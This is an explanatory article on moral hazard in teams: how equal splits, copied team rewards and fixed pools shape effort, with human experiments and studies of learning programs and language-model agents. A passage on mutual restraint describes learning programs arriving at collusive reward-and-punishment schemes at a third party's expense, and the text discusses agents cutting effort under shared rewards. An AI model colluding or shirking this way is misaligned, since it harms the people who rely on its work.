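# Pooled rewards and low effort among multiple learning agents

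## How rewards are divided and why the division affects effort

A pooled reward depends on what several agents achieve together, or on how they divide a common pot, rather than on each agent's own output alone. Examples include the yearly profit that partners in a law firm split, a fixed wage bill that farm hands divide according to how much each of them picked, and a single team score that a developer uses to train several computer programs together. Each agent chooses how much effort to make and usually bears the burden of that effort alone. Economists have studied the resulting incentive problem since at least the 1970s under the name "moral hazard in teams". Moral hazard here means that nobody can see how much effort an agent makes, so nobody can pay for it directly. Machine-learning researchers encounter the same problem when several learning programs share one task.

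Pooling rewards can lead to too little effort or too much. In the simplest model, five agents who split their output equally each put in a fifth of the effort that would be best for the group. If five agents instead compete for shares of a fixed pot, they can waste effort worth four fifths of the pot trying to outdo one another.

An agent here is anything that chooses among actions and receives a reward, such as a person, a firm or a program. Effort is any action that improves the result at some cost to the agent who takes it. A person's reward is mostly money, while a program's reward is a number that its developer computes and the training procedure is designed to increase. An agent's payoff is its reward minus the cost of its effort. Since each payoff also depends on what the others do, the agents are playing a game in the mathematical sense. The standard prediction for a game is its equilibrium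 (or Nash equilibrium), a combination of behaviours in which no agent gains by changing only its own. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. Effort is efficient when it maximises the total value of the output minus everyone's effort costs, and under pooled rewards equilibrium effort can be far from efficient.

Whether agents ever reach an equilibrium depends on their learning dynamics, the rules by which they adjust their behaviour over time. Under best-response dynamics, an agent switches to whatever action earns the highest reward against the others' current actions. A policy-gradient learner makes small shifts in the direction that raised its measured reward. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of the value of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) points out that Q-learning converges on the best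 reply against opponents who never change. That guarantee no longer holds once all the agents are learning, because each agent's opponents are then changing too. The equilibrium is therefore a prediction to check against what learners do. A program can also arrive at low effort through its updates alone, without having a motive for it.

### What effort costs a learning program

A person who works harder gets tired, but it is less obvious what a program gives up. If an agent gives up nothing by working harder, any share of the output, however small, is enough to motivate full effort. The theory therefore applies to AI systems only where working harder means giving something up.

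The most obvious thing effort requires is computation. A language model produces text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and using more tokens for reasoning tends to raise accuracy up to some ceiling. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, treat the number of tokens x as hidden effort. The agent receives a share α of the quality of its work and loses c per token, so its payoff is αq(x) − cx. Quality, q(x) = M(1 − e^(−kx)), rises quickly at first and then levels off below the ceiling M. The first token brings the agent αMk. If that is no more than c, meaning that α is at or below the threshold τ = c/(Mk), the agent does best to use no tokens. Above the threshold, its best budget is ln(α/τ)/k tokens, which gives quality M(1 − τ/α).

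Sreenivas and Larson's model has one agent and one client, but an agent's share can also shrink because teammates take the rest. Suppose the threshold τ is 0.15 and the team's output is the sum of its members' work. An agent that keeps everything it produces works up to 85% of its ceiling. One of five equal sharers stops at 25%, and one of seven, with a share of about 0.14, does nothing. Sreenivas and Larson fitted their curves to six pairings of open-weight models on two benchmarks, then had simple bandit algorithms, which learn by trial and error, play both the client and the agent. The algorithms ended up close to the predicted contracts and budgets, which is some evidence that the threshold matters for learning programs and not only for agents that calculate their best choice exactly.

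Developers also discourage effort deliberately, to save computing costs. They do this with a length penalty, a term in the training reward that lowers the reward for long answers. The simplest kind, which *DLER* (2025) re-examines, gives zero reward to any answer that exceeds a fixed token limit. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes subtler ones, such as a penalty that shrinks on problems the model often gets wrong, so that hard questions still receive long reasoning. This adjustment seems useful. In a comparison in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a fixed penalty per reasoning step shortened answers but badly hurt accuracy on difficult benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition.

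Time discounting, which values later rewards less, also penalizes tokens. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) multiply the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens and γ is slightly below 1. At γ = 0.999, a correct answer is worth 0.67 after 400 tokens and 0.61 after 500. They prove that if γ is close enough to 1, the best policy reaches the highest attainable accuracy and uses the fewest tokens among equally accurate policies. On a set of grade-school mathematics problems, one seven-billion-parameter model went from 218 tokens per answer to 170 with its accuracy unchanged at 91%, but a stronger discount reduced accuracy. These are single learners with no teammates to exploit, so low effort in a team of programs may come from too large a token penalty. Running one agent alone under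 the same penalty is an easy way to test this.

Effort can also require an agent to give up reward it would have earned elsewhere. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) studies this in a text game. Each agent has a case with one secretly unsafe option, which only another agent can identify. To do so, that other agent must pay a query fee k and give up a question of its own, worth 0.35. In a version with two agents, one of them scripted, a query guaranteed a team success worth 1 in total, and Malenfant varied the share α of that success that went to the agent deciding whether to query. Querying increases that agent's reward only if α exceeds 0.35 + k. An equal half share is therefore enough when the fee is 0.10 but not when it is 0.30, even though the team would gain 1 and the agent would give up only 0.65.

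OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra switched from skipping the query to making it very near the predicted share, with average errors of 0.013, 0.030 and 0.024 across nine fees. Anthropic's Fable 5 did not, and queried in 97.9% of the decisions where querying lost it money, even though it answered every question about the payoffs correctly. In the full game, without the scripted partner, it queried in only 5.6% of cases at a fee of 0.15, so its high rate with the scripted partner does not show a dependable willingness to help. The models read the payoffs in their instructions and did not train on them in this experiment, so the results concern how models respond to a stated incentive, not how they learn from rewards.

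### Three ways to divide the reward

Suppose n agents exert efforts e₁ to eₙ, and output is the sum of those efforts. Agent i incurs a penalty of eᵢ²/2, so each further bit of effort adds more to the penalty than the last. At the margin, a unit of effort by agent i adds 1 to output and eᵢ to its penalty, so the efficient effort for the group is 1 per agent.

Under an equal split, each agent receives 1/n of the output, and agent i's payoff is

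(e₁ + … + eₙ)/n − eᵢ²/2.

Increasing effort still subtracts eᵢ per unit from the agent's payoff but now adds only 1/n, so the agent stops at eᵢ = 1/n. The other agents' efforts don't affect this choice because they enter the payoff as a separate sum. With five agents, each puts in 0.2 and nets 0.18, whereas each would net 0.5 if all five put in 1.

A gradient learner reaches the same effort level, 1/n, without solving for it. The slope of its payoff is 1/n − eᵢ, and at each step it changes its effort by a small multiple of that slope. If the multiple is 0.1, the distance to 1/n shrinks by a tenth each time. Five learners that start at the efficient level of 1 fall to about 0.3 after twenty steps. Each learner's change would raise its own payoff if the others' efforts stayed fixed, but because all five reduce their effort, all their payoffs fall at every step.

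Cooperative reinforcement learning usually works with a copied team reward instead: every agent receives the whole team score as its own. The payoff becomes

(e₁ + … + eₙ) − eᵢ²/2,

with slope 1 − eᵢ, and each agent chooses 1. The incentive to free ride is gone. With five agents the output is 5 and the rewards add up to 25, which no partnership could pay in money.

An agent's effort depends on its marginal reward relative to its own marginal cost, so scaling the reward alone can undo the benefit of copying the team score to every agent. Suppose the developer divides the team score by n to keep the numbers in a convenient range but leaves each agent's token penalty at full size. The slope is then 1/n − eᵢ again, the same as under an equal split. If the team score already includes all the agents' penalties, dividing it by n doesn't change the best level of effort, because shrinking the whole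 curve doesn't move its highest point.

The third rule is a fixed pool: a pot V whose size does not depend on effort, with each agent's share proportional to its effort. Let effort cost c per unit and write S for the sum of all efforts. Agent i's payoff is

V·eᵢ/S − c·eᵢ.

Its slope is V(S − eᵢ)/S² − c. Set that to zero, put in equal efforts so that S = n·e, and the result is

e = V(n − 1)/(n²c).

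Each agent's payoff is then V/n². *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of such games, derives the same formulas and shows that this equilibrium is the only one. For V = 100, c = 1 and n = 5, each agent exerts 16 units of effort, receives 20 and nets 4. If all five cut their effort equally to almost nothing, each would still receive 20 and net nearly all of it.

The agents do not keep their spending low, at least not in a single round. If all five spend 1, each nets 19, but any one of them would do best by spending 16 instead, which takes 80% of the pot and nets 64. A fixed pool therefore raises effort, whereas an equal split lowers it, and the agents end up poorer. Whether the effort is wasted depends on whether anyone else benefits. Corchón distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value to society, such as the fight for a monopoly, from contests like research and development,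 which a planner might even want to subsidise. An employer who gets more fruit picked for the same wage bill also benefits, even if the pickers would prefer a slower pace.

Learners reach the fixed-pool equilibrium less reliably than the equal-split one because each agent's best effort depends on what its rivals do. Ghosh and Goldberg (2023), in *Best-Response Dynamics in Lottery Contests*, show that identical agents who keep jumping to their best replies reach it quickly, while even two unequal agents may never settle. The jumps seem to cause much of this instability, since *Continuous-Time Best-Response and Related Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2024) proves rapid convergence when agents move smoothly towards their best replies. A policy-gradient learner with small steps is closer to the smooth case, though it has to estimate from noisy trials what the theorem assumes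 the agents know.

### Why no exact division of the output works

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no formula for dividing a team's output, whether an equal split or any other, makes efficient effort an equilibrium if pay depends only on total output and the shares always add up to exactly that output. This holds for any team of two or more.

Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains why dividing output among agents cannot give all of them the incentive to work efficiently. At the efficient level of effort, a little more effort by any agent adds as much to output as the agent loses by exerting it. An agent will work up to that level only if its pay rises by one unit for each extra unit of output. With n agents, total pay would then have to rise by n units, but total pay equals output, so it rises by only one.

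As Border points out, this short argument covers only smooth pay rules. A rule with a sudden jump, such as a bonus for hitting a target, has no slope at the jump. The full proof covers these rules too, by using the effort a slacker saves. Suppose the five agents above are at their efficient effort of 1, with an output of 5. If one of them slackened by 0.01, output would fall to 4.99 and the slacker would save 0.00995 in effort. To deter this, the slacker's pay must be at least 0.00995 lower when output is 4.99. Because nobody can tell who slackened, the same must hold for all five agents, so their total pay must fall by at least 0.04975. But under an exact division, total pay falls by only 0.01, the same amount as output.

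Leaving some of the output unpaid solves this problem. If each of the five agents is promised 0.9 when output reaches 5 and nothing when it falls short, an agent that does its part nets 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and one that slackens nets zero at best, so efficient effort is an equilibrium. Holmstrom saw a new job here for the principal, the owner or manager outside the team, who would run a pay scheme whose payments do not add up to the output.

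The team needs an outsider because, when output falls short, all the members would like to tear up the contract and share what there is. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that they must therefore commit beforehand to surrender the output to someone else. But this gives the outsider a reason to want the team to fail. In the example, the outsider keeps 0.5 when the team succeeds. By paying one member 0.5 to do nothing, the outsider would collect the remaining output of 4 and end up 3 better off than if the team had succeeded, and the member would be better off too. *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking* (1984) gives this danger as a reason why firms rely on supervisors more than on such schemes, even though supervision costs money.

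The theorem assumes that agents value money in proportion to the amount. Rasmusen shows that sufficiently risk-averse agents can work efficiently under an exact division if a shortfall triggers a lottery, for instance one in which a randomly chosen member takes everything and the rest pay. The theorem also assumes that the output is a single number. According to *Joint Production in Teams*, efficient effort and an exact division are almost always compatible when the output has enough separate dimensions. Two dimensions are enough for three agents with one kind of effort each, presumably because the pattern of the shortfall then gives some information about who caused it.

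The budget constraint mostly does not arise for programs in training. A dollar paid to one partner cannot also go to another, but a training reward is a number, and a developer can give the same number to every agent. The short proof required each agent's reward to rise one for one with output, and a copied team reward does this without an outsider having to confiscate anything. The constraint returns where agents earn something scarce, such as money. Sreenivas and Larson expect markets in which AI agents with separate economic interests hire one another, and there somebody would have to divide the fee for a joint job.

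### Four causes of low effort

Low effort looks much the same whatever its cause, with careless work and skipped checks. At least four mechanisms can produce it, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

Free riding is low effort that arises because an agent bears the full burden of its effort but receives only part of the benefit. The clearest case is an equal split, which a laboratory experiment tests with groups of six workers who share their revenue. A free-riding agent loses by working harder alone, and it would still shirk if all its teammates worked as hard as they could. The best sign of free riding is how an agent responds to a change in its own share. If one agent receives a larger part of the benefit and nothing else changes, its effort should rise, as it did for three of the models in Malenfant's game. More training does not help, since it only brings the learner closer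 to 1/n.

Mutual restraint is low effort that rivals keep up jointly because they would all lose by competing. It is usually called collusion when it comes at the expense of a third party, such as a customer or an employer. It arises when the pool is fixed, where low effort is not an equilibrium of a single round but can become one when the agents meet repeatedly and remember. In the example with a pot of 100, an agent that works harder while its rivals hold back nets 64 instead of 19, a gain of 45. If its rivals respond by permanently returning to an effort of 16 each, it nets 4 in every later round, 15 less than under restraint. Restraint therefore holds if the agent values each round at least three quarters as much as the one before. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) studies learning programs that can arrive at such reward-and-punishment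 schemes when their strategies depend on recent history. An experimenter can test for mutual restraint by forcing one agent to work harder for a single round. The agent's payoff jumps, which would not happen to a free rider, and then its rivals retaliate. Another sign is that effort rises once the agents can no longer see what the others did. Field evidence on this point comes from fruit pickers paid from a fixed pool.

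In a coordination failure, low effort persists although a high-effort equilibrium exists that everyone prefers. Rasmusen warns that contracts which make efficient effort an equilibrium need not make it the only one, and the bonus scheme above is an example. If all five agents do nothing, one that raises its effort to 1 loses 0.5 and earns no bonus, because output is still far short of 5. No agent moves alone, though each would net 0.4 if they all moved together. A lone increase also leaves an agent worse off under free riding, so it can't distinguish the two problems. A test that can is to raise all the agents to high effort at once, keep the rewards the same, and then let the agents choose their own effort again. Free riders return to low effort, whereas agents whose only problem was coordination keep their effort high. The test needs some care with learning programs, because their random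 exploratory actions can make the whole group miss a target and return to low effort.

Credit-assignment failure is low effort that arises because the learning signal does not show an agent what its own actions contributed. It can occur even under a copied team reward, where the incentives are right. The agent's extra effort raises the team score, but the score also changes with everything its teammates try. If each teammate's contribution varies independently by the same amount, the number of trials an agent needs to detect its own effect grows in proportion to the number of teammates, so an agent on a team of 101 needs about 25 times as many as one on a team of five. As under mutual restraint, an exact calculation would show that the agent gains by working harder even if no other agent does, but here no rival retaliates when it does. Longer training or a cleaner signal should raise effort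 without changing what the agents stand to gain. Difference rewards provide a cleaner signal by comparing the team score with an estimate of the score without the agent. Malenfant provides another by replaying the same episode with and without an agent's query and crediting the agent only if, in every hidden state that looks the same from the outside, the query beats the best alternative after its costs.

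## Six workers who split their revenue equally

In *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, Nalbantian and Schotter (1997) compared an equal split with five other pay schemes, using 408 students at New York University. Most of them worked in anonymous groups of six. In each round, every member typed a number from 0 to 100, which represented effort, though the instructions never called it that. Choosing a number e cost the member e²/100 points. The group's output was the sum of the six numbers plus a random shock between −40 and +40, and each unit of output sold for 1.5 points. After the round, members saw the group's output but not one another's numbers, and because of the shock they could not be sure that low output meant someone had slacked. Each group played 25 rounds under one scheme and then, with the same members, 25 under another.

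Each extra unit of effort brings in 1.5 points of revenue. It costs 2e/100 points for a worker whose effort is already e, so the gain equals the cost at e = 75, the efficient effort. If all six workers choose 75, expected revenue is 675 points. Each worker receives 112.5 points, and subtracting the effort cost of 56.25 leaves 56.25.

Under an equal split, the worker keeps a sixth of the 1.5 points, or 0.25. That equals 2e/100 at e = 12.5, which is a sixth of the efficient effort, consistent with the 1/n rule. As before, this effort is a worker's best choice whatever the others do. If all six choose it, each nets about 17 points.

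The students began well above this level and moved towards it. Mean effort under the equal split fell from 34.86 in round 1 to 18.63 in round 25, much as contributions decline in public goods games. If all six members had chosen the mean effort in both rounds, each member's net earnings would have fallen from about 40 points to about 24.

Effort never fell all the way to 12.5, but this is weak evidence of lasting goodwill. A worker whose effort differs from 12.5 by d loses d²/100 points a round. That loss is 5 points at an effort of 34.86 but only 0.38 points at 18.63, or about a quarter of a cent at the experiment's exchange rate, so the students had little reason to lower their effort the rest of the way.

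### Five alternatives to the equal split

The group target follows Holmstrom's proposal of leaving some output unpaid when a team falls short. If output reaches 450, the six members share all the revenue. Otherwise, each gets a penalty wage of 1.125 points. A worker who causes the group to miss the target loses a share worth about 112 points, which makes an effort of 75 by everyone an equilibrium. But even if everyone chooses 75, an unlucky shock makes the group miss about half the time, and Nalbantian and Schotter put each worker's expected net earnings at only 3.5 points, compared with a certain 1.125 for a worker who does nothing. As with the bonus scheme in the five-agent example, zero effort by everyone is also an equilibrium.

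Their profit-sharing scheme has the same form, but with a much lower output target of 75 and a penalty wage of zero. The predicted effort is 19.1 per worker, or about 115 in total, which is just enough for output to reach the target after the worst possible shock. The original plan was to guarantee each worker 18.75 points, the expected revenue share under the equal split, but the best choice would then have been zero effort.

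Gainsharing replaces the fixed target with one based on the group's own record, in this case its average output over the last ten rounds of the equal split. Members got nothing if they missed the target. Because the target depended on each group's earlier output, there was no general prediction. The students did not know in advance that their output would set a later target. Workers in a real firm would probably find out, and would then have a reason to keep output low while the firm was measuring it.

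In the competing-teams scheme, two groups of six each split their own revenue equally, and the group with the lower output pays 360 points to the other. Each winner gains 60 points and each loser gives up 60, so winning instead of losing is worth 120 points to a member. When the groups are level, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by 1/80, which adds 1.5 points to the worker's expected earnings from the contest. At an effort of 75, that unit also costs 1.5 points, so Nalbantian and Schotter predicted 75. Counting the worker's 0.25-point share of the extra revenue as well would put the equilibrium at 87.5. The students' effort fell well short of both figures.

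The transfer costs the firm nothing because it only moves money between the groups. This is consistent with Holmstrom's theorem, which concerns a team whose pay depends only on its own output. Here the rival group supplies the money that an outsider would otherwise have to provide.

Individual monitoring removes the group reward. A worker receives 112.5 points for an effort of 75, and the employer checks each worker with a fixed probability. A worker caught below 75 gets only 18.75 points. Exerting the full effort of 75 nets a worker 56.25 points. A worker who does nothing expects 46.9 points if the chance of a check is 70%, but 84.4 if it is 30%. The break-even chance is 60%, so the theory predicts full effort at 70% and none at 30%.

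| Scheme | Predicted effort | Observed effort |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 12.5 | 34.9 in round 1, 18.6 in round 25 |
| Group target of 450 | 75 | about 35 early on, with later collapses |
| Profit sharing | 19.1 | about 21 early on |
| Gainsharing | no prediction | about 25 early on |
| Competing teams | 75 | about 40 early on |
| Monitoring, 70% chance | 75 | median of 75 |
| Monitoring, 30% chance | 0 | median near 0 |

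The early figures for the four schemes in the middle of the table come from Nalbantian and Schotter's regression of effort in the first five rounds. They apply to groups that had just finished 25 rounds of the equal split with an average effort between 10 and 20. Monitoring matched the theory best, though only 30 students took part in those experiments and nobody had to pay for the checks. Under every group scheme, average output in the last five rounds stayed below 300, whereas efficient effort would have produced 450.

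### Why competition held up better than a target

Competing teams and group targets had the same predicted effort, and their results were similar at first. In the regression for the first five rounds, effort was about 5 points higher under competition. For the last five rounds, it was about 25 points higher, comparing groups that had started equally well. Output under a target typically collapsed after a group had missed it often enough. Nalbantian and Schotter tried lowering the target to 240 and, separately, removing the random shocks, but competition still did better.

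A likely reason is what a worker can gain alone when everyone's effort is low. Suppose every worker's effort is 18. In a contest between evenly matched teams, a worker who adds one unit of effort earns about 1.75 points and loses 0.36 for the effort, so each worker gains by raising effort even if no one else does. Under the group target, the six workers produce 108 units in total, which is so far below the required 450 that one worker's increase earns nothing. Low effort under a missed target is therefore a coordination failure, and changing the equal split to a group target can replace one cause of low effort with another.

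It is less clear why the competing teams stopped so far below 75. If both teams were at 40, a single member who moved to 75 would have gained roughly 10 points a round. Mutual restraint is an unlikely explanation, since all twelve workers would have earned more at 75 than at 40. The students may have found the benefit hard to see within 25 rounds, because ten extra units of effort raise the chance of winning from 50% to about 62%.

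A smoother prize seems to help. *A new solution for the moral hazard problem in team production* (Guillen, Merrett and Slonim, 2013) tested a transfer between two teams of four that was proportional to the gap in their contributions. Without the transfer, members lost by contributing, because each point they put into the team's project returned only 0.5 points to them. The transfer raised that return to 1.25, so contributing everything was each member's best choice whatever the others did. Over ten rounds, average contributions were more than 50 percentage points higher than in a control group without the transfer. Contributions in the control group fell to about 10% by the last round, while those under the transfer did not decline.

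In another version, an outside party paid the leading team, and the trailing team paid nothing. The theory predicts that one team will then contribute everything and the other nothing, and the results were consistent with that. A team that cannot win has no reason to try if it pays nothing for losing. Under the proportional transfer, even a team that is certain to lose gains by narrowing the gap. Competition raised contributions somewhat even when Guillen and colleagues held the return constant, so the higher return did not account for the whole improvement.

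Free riding can persist within teams even when the teams compete with each other. *Adding Tournament to Tournament* reports an experiment in which prizes for the better team raised effort, but substantial free riding remained and effort declined over time. Adding prizes for individuals within each team sustained effort.

Rivalry between teams may also encourage teammates to cooperate. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025) tested this with two teams of three language-model agents. The agents played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. For two of the three models tested, cooperation was highest when agents played teammates as well as rivals and the teams competed for the higher score. However, the instructions in that condition told each agent to seek a high score for its group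 as well as for itself. Two teammates earn 6 points in total if both cooperate and only 5 if one defects, so the instruction could explain the cooperation without any effect of rivalry. Teammates never played each other in the condition with rivalry alone, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

### How earlier low effort carries over

Nalbantian and Schotter ran three of the group schemes (the group target, profit sharing and competing teams) before the equal split with some groups and after it with others. Under all three, effort was higher in almost every round when the scheme came first. Among groups that had already played the equal split, those whose effort had fallen lowest also started lowest under the new scheme. Compared with groups that had ended the equal split with effort between 30 and 40, groups that had ended between 10 and 20 started about 14 points lower, and groups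 that had ended below 10 started 19 points lower.

These differences probably overstate the effect of a group's history. Some groups may have contained more selfish or cautious people, who would choose low numbers under any scheme. Groups that had finished the equal split had also played for 25 rounds, and their effort might have fallen by then whatever the scheme. No group went from one high-effort scheme to another, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the equal split from that of time.

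Good habits carried over less. Groups that moved from a better scheme to the equal split started at about the same level of effort regardless of what they had done before, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. Under monitoring, groups of students who had worked hard with a 70% chance of a check dropped to a median effort of practically zero when the chance fell to 30%, while groups that faced the 30% chance first sometimes had medians above zero.

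The asymmetry makes sense if history matters mainly because it shapes what workers expect from one another. A worker's best effort under an equal split is 12.5 regardless of those expectations, but under a group target it depends on them, because high effort pays only if the others also work hard. Six people who have watched their output fall for 25 rounds have little reason to expect that of each other. Schotter (1996), in *Worker Trust, System Vulnerability, and the Performance of Work Groups*, concluded that a group's performance depends on how well the workers' trust matches the scheme's vulnerability, meaning how badly one member's mistake can hurt the rest.

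Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) found a related effect in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, where they varied both trust and the enforcement of agreements. Trust could matter more when enforcement was strong, because trust influenced which of several equilibria people reached. A better contract may therefore do little to help a group whose members don't trust each other.

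If the rewards change after low effort has set in, effort should then improve less than it would in a new group given the same rewards. A scheme that pays each worker for a small individual increase is safer than one that pays only when everybody improves together. Guillen and colleagues' results suggest that recovery is possible. Their participants had just played ten rounds of the ordinary contribution game, yet they made high contributions from the first round under the proportional transfer. But they also had new partners by then, so the stronger incentive may not fully explain the high contributions. Changing a group's members along with its pay scheme could therefore be worth trying.

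Programs that learn by small steps could get stuck in the same way, even without expectations about their partners. If they start on a group target with the low effort they learned under an equal split, a small increase in effort earns no reward and lowers their net payoff, so their updates reduce effort further.

### When an equal split does well

Freeman, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Team Incentives and Lower Ability Workers*, found higher output under equal sharing than under a winner-takes-all rule. They recruited 248 students at Zhejiang University in China to drag sliders on a screen to their exact midpoint. After a practice round and a paid round alone, the students worked in random pairs for four minutes. In some pairs the members split their earnings equally, in others each member kept their own, and in the rest the better performer took everything. When pairs had no minimum target,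 average output was 88.7 sliders under equal sharing, 86.6 under individual pay and 76.6 under winner-takes-all.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the competitions differed. Here the two members of a pair competed with each other, while Nalbantian and Schotter had whole teams compete and split revenue equally within each team. The students also knew their partner's earlier score, so the weaker member of a pair could see that winning was unlikely. These weaker members accounted for almost all of the gap between equal sharing and winner-takes-all. They completed about 4.4 more sliders under equal sharing, after adjusting for their earlier scores, while the stronger members did about the same under every rule.

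Freeman and colleagues attribute the extra output to guilt about letting a partner down. In conversations they recorded later in the experiment, weaker members of 24 pairs mentioned such feelings, which gives this explanation some direct support. Discouragement under winner-takes-all is another plausible explanation. Weaker members also did somewhat better under individual pay than under winner-takes-all, but the difference was too uncertain to rely on.

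The comparison between equal sharing and individual pay is the better test of free riding. A member of a pair keeps half of their extra earnings under equal sharing and all of them under individual pay, yet output was about the same. But several features of the design made free riding unlikely. Each member kept a half, rather than the sixth they would keep in a team of six, and could see the other's score in real time. Earlier studies had also found that output on the slider task responds little to money, so halving the reward should not make much difference. Freeman and colleagues expect free riding to become stronger relative to guilt in larger teams.

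Equal sharing also affected work after it ended. The pairs later chose a rule for another four minutes of work, and 27 of the 42 pairs that had started with equal sharing switched to individual pay. Students who had started with equal sharing still completed about 2.5 more sliders in that final period than those who had started with winner-takes-all. Nalbantian and Schotter did not find that a good start carried over in this way when their groups moved to an equal split. Most pairs here moved to individual pay, which did not encourage them to free ride.

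### Rankings and prizes on a fruit farm

In *Team Incentives*, Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2012) tested competition between teams on a British fruit farm. Throughout the 2005 season, workers picked in teams of about five and divided the team's pay equally. In early August the farm began posting each team's productivity daily, and in early September it added a weekly cash prize for the best team. Productivity fell by 14% after the rankings began, then rose by 24% after the prizes were added. Rankings and prizes together brought no clear gain over the equal split alone.

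Unlike the students in the laboratory, the workers could choose new teammates every week. Before the rankings, many chose friends. Bandiera and colleagues model a friend as someone who also cares about a teammate's earnings. In their model, a worker who values a friend's pound half as much as their own puts in 50% more effort among friends than among strangers. Stronger incentives make good pickers want to team up with other good pickers, even if that means leaving slower friends. Once the rankings began, the share of possible friendships present in a team fell from 21% to 13%, and teammates became more alike in ability. Total effort falls if the incentive is strong enough to separate friends but too weak to make up for workers caring less about their teammates' earnings.

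The results fit this account. Rankings reduced productivity among the least productive teams and had no detectable effect on teams above the middle. Rankings also had no clear effect on teams that stayed together, while prizes raised those teams' productivity by about 25%. But only 14 of the 407 teams lasted through all three periods, and teams that chose to stay together may have been unusual. The whole farm changed schemes at the same time, so no group stayed on the old scheme for comparison. Productivity in the previous season did not shift around the same dates, which makes a seasonal explanation less likely.

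The prize was also weaker and harder to win than the laboratory transfer. Its expected value to a team was between 5% and 22% of average weekly team earnings, depending on the team's chances of winning, and many teams competed for it. In Nalbantian and Schotter's contest, the difference between winning and losing was larger than a worker's share of the revenue at efficient effort, and each team had only one rival. Bandiera and colleagues estimate that this contest raised average effort by 66% over the equal split. On the farm, the prize raised productivity among middling and strong teams but not among those near the bottom, which had little chance of winning.

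## Public goods games with people and with language models

Nalbantian and Schotter's students shared the revenue from a joint output. Most experiments on free riding use a simpler set-up, the public goods game, in which players decide how much money to put into a common pot. Each of n players receives e tokens and contributes some number of them, cᵢ. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor α, which is greater than 1 but less than n, and divides it equally among all the players, including those who gave nothing. Player i earns

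e − cᵢ + α(c₁ + … + cₙ)/n.

In a common version, four players get 20 tokens each, and the pot is multiplied by 1.6 and split equally, so each token contributed returns 0.4 to every player. If all four contribute everything, the pot grows from 80 to 128 and each player earns 32. If one of them keeps the 20 tokens, the pot grows from 60 to 96, and the free rider earns 44 while the other three earn 24 each. If nobody contributes, everyone earns 20.

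The pot works like an equal split, except that a player loses money on even the first token contributed. Each token contributed costs its owner 1 and returns 0.4, so a player who only wants money should contribute nothing, whatever the others do.

People still contribute a good deal, on average 37.7% of their endowment in a meta-analysis of 27 studies cited in the review *Aging and wisdom*. Contributions usually start at around half the endowment and then fall. In one version of the experiment in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation* (Burton-Chellew and Guérin, 2022), they fell from 49% to 18% over nine rounds. The paper also cites a comparison of 237 games in which the average decline was 2.4 percentage points per round.

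### Why people give less over time

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr argue that many people are conditional cooperators, who give if others give and stop when their partners disappoint them. For their main evidence, they asked people to state in advance how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Many said they would give more when the others did. Burton-Chellew and West argue instead that most players want money but misunderstand the game at first, and gradually learn from their earnings that giving loses money.

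If contributions decline because people learn from their payoffs, a program that adjusts to its measured reward could show the same decline. If they decline because people are disappointed, the human results are weaker evidence about programs, which may have no sense of fairness.

Most experiments cannot separate the two explanations because players see both their own earnings and the other players' contributions after each round. Burton-Chellew and Guérin varied this information between groups. Their 616 participants, mostly students in Lausanne, played the four-player game above for nine rounds. Contributions fell by 3.6 points per round among people who saw only their own earnings, and by 1.9 points among those who saw only their partners' contributions. The decline was 1.5 points per round faster among people who saw both than among those who saw only their partners' contributions. Anyone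 who understood the game could have calculated their earnings from their partners' contributions, so this result is hard to explain unless many players did not understand the game.

Other parts of the experiment also suggest confusion. Before the main game, participants played one round with computer partners that chose at random. Contributing in that round lost the participant money and benefited nobody else, yet 82% contributed something, and the average contribution was 41% of the endowment. Only a quarter of participants knew that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what the others do. This misunderstanding also weakens the evidence from people's advance statements, since a selfish player who wrongly thinks that matching the others earns more will also say they would match them.

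The evidence against conditional cooperation is weaker than the evidence for learning. Contributions fell about 0.9 points per round faster when people saw their partners' contributions than when they saw nothing. That difference was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval extends to about 2.2 points, which is nearly as large as the average decline in the 237 games. Disappointment could therefore have a substantial effect that this experiment was too small to detect.

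Some experimenters use a "black box" version of the game, in which players enter a number and see what they earn without knowing that other people are involved. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* reports that people learned to make more profitable choices even when their partners were computers playing at random. People can evidently learn from payoffs alone, though they may behave differently when they know they belong to a group.

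Restarts provide evidence against the idea that contributions decline because players learn that giving loses money. In this test, which James Andreoni introduced in 1988, the experimenter lets contributions decline and then unexpectedly starts the game again. Contributions usually rebound, as they did after ten rounds in the control conditions of *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, whereas players who had learned that giving loses money should keep giving little. But a selfish player who understands the game might also give at the start of a new sequence, hoping to encourage the others and exploit them later.

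In *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026) found the same pattern outside the laboratory. They followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically of five people, was jointly responsible for a loan, and all members lost access to future credit if the group did not repay in full. Among groups that took another loan, the share of the monthly payment that arrived within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 points per month, then jumped by 4.24 points when the next loan began. The decline was faster after each restart. Borrowers told interviewers that members became "relaxed" or "tired of paying".

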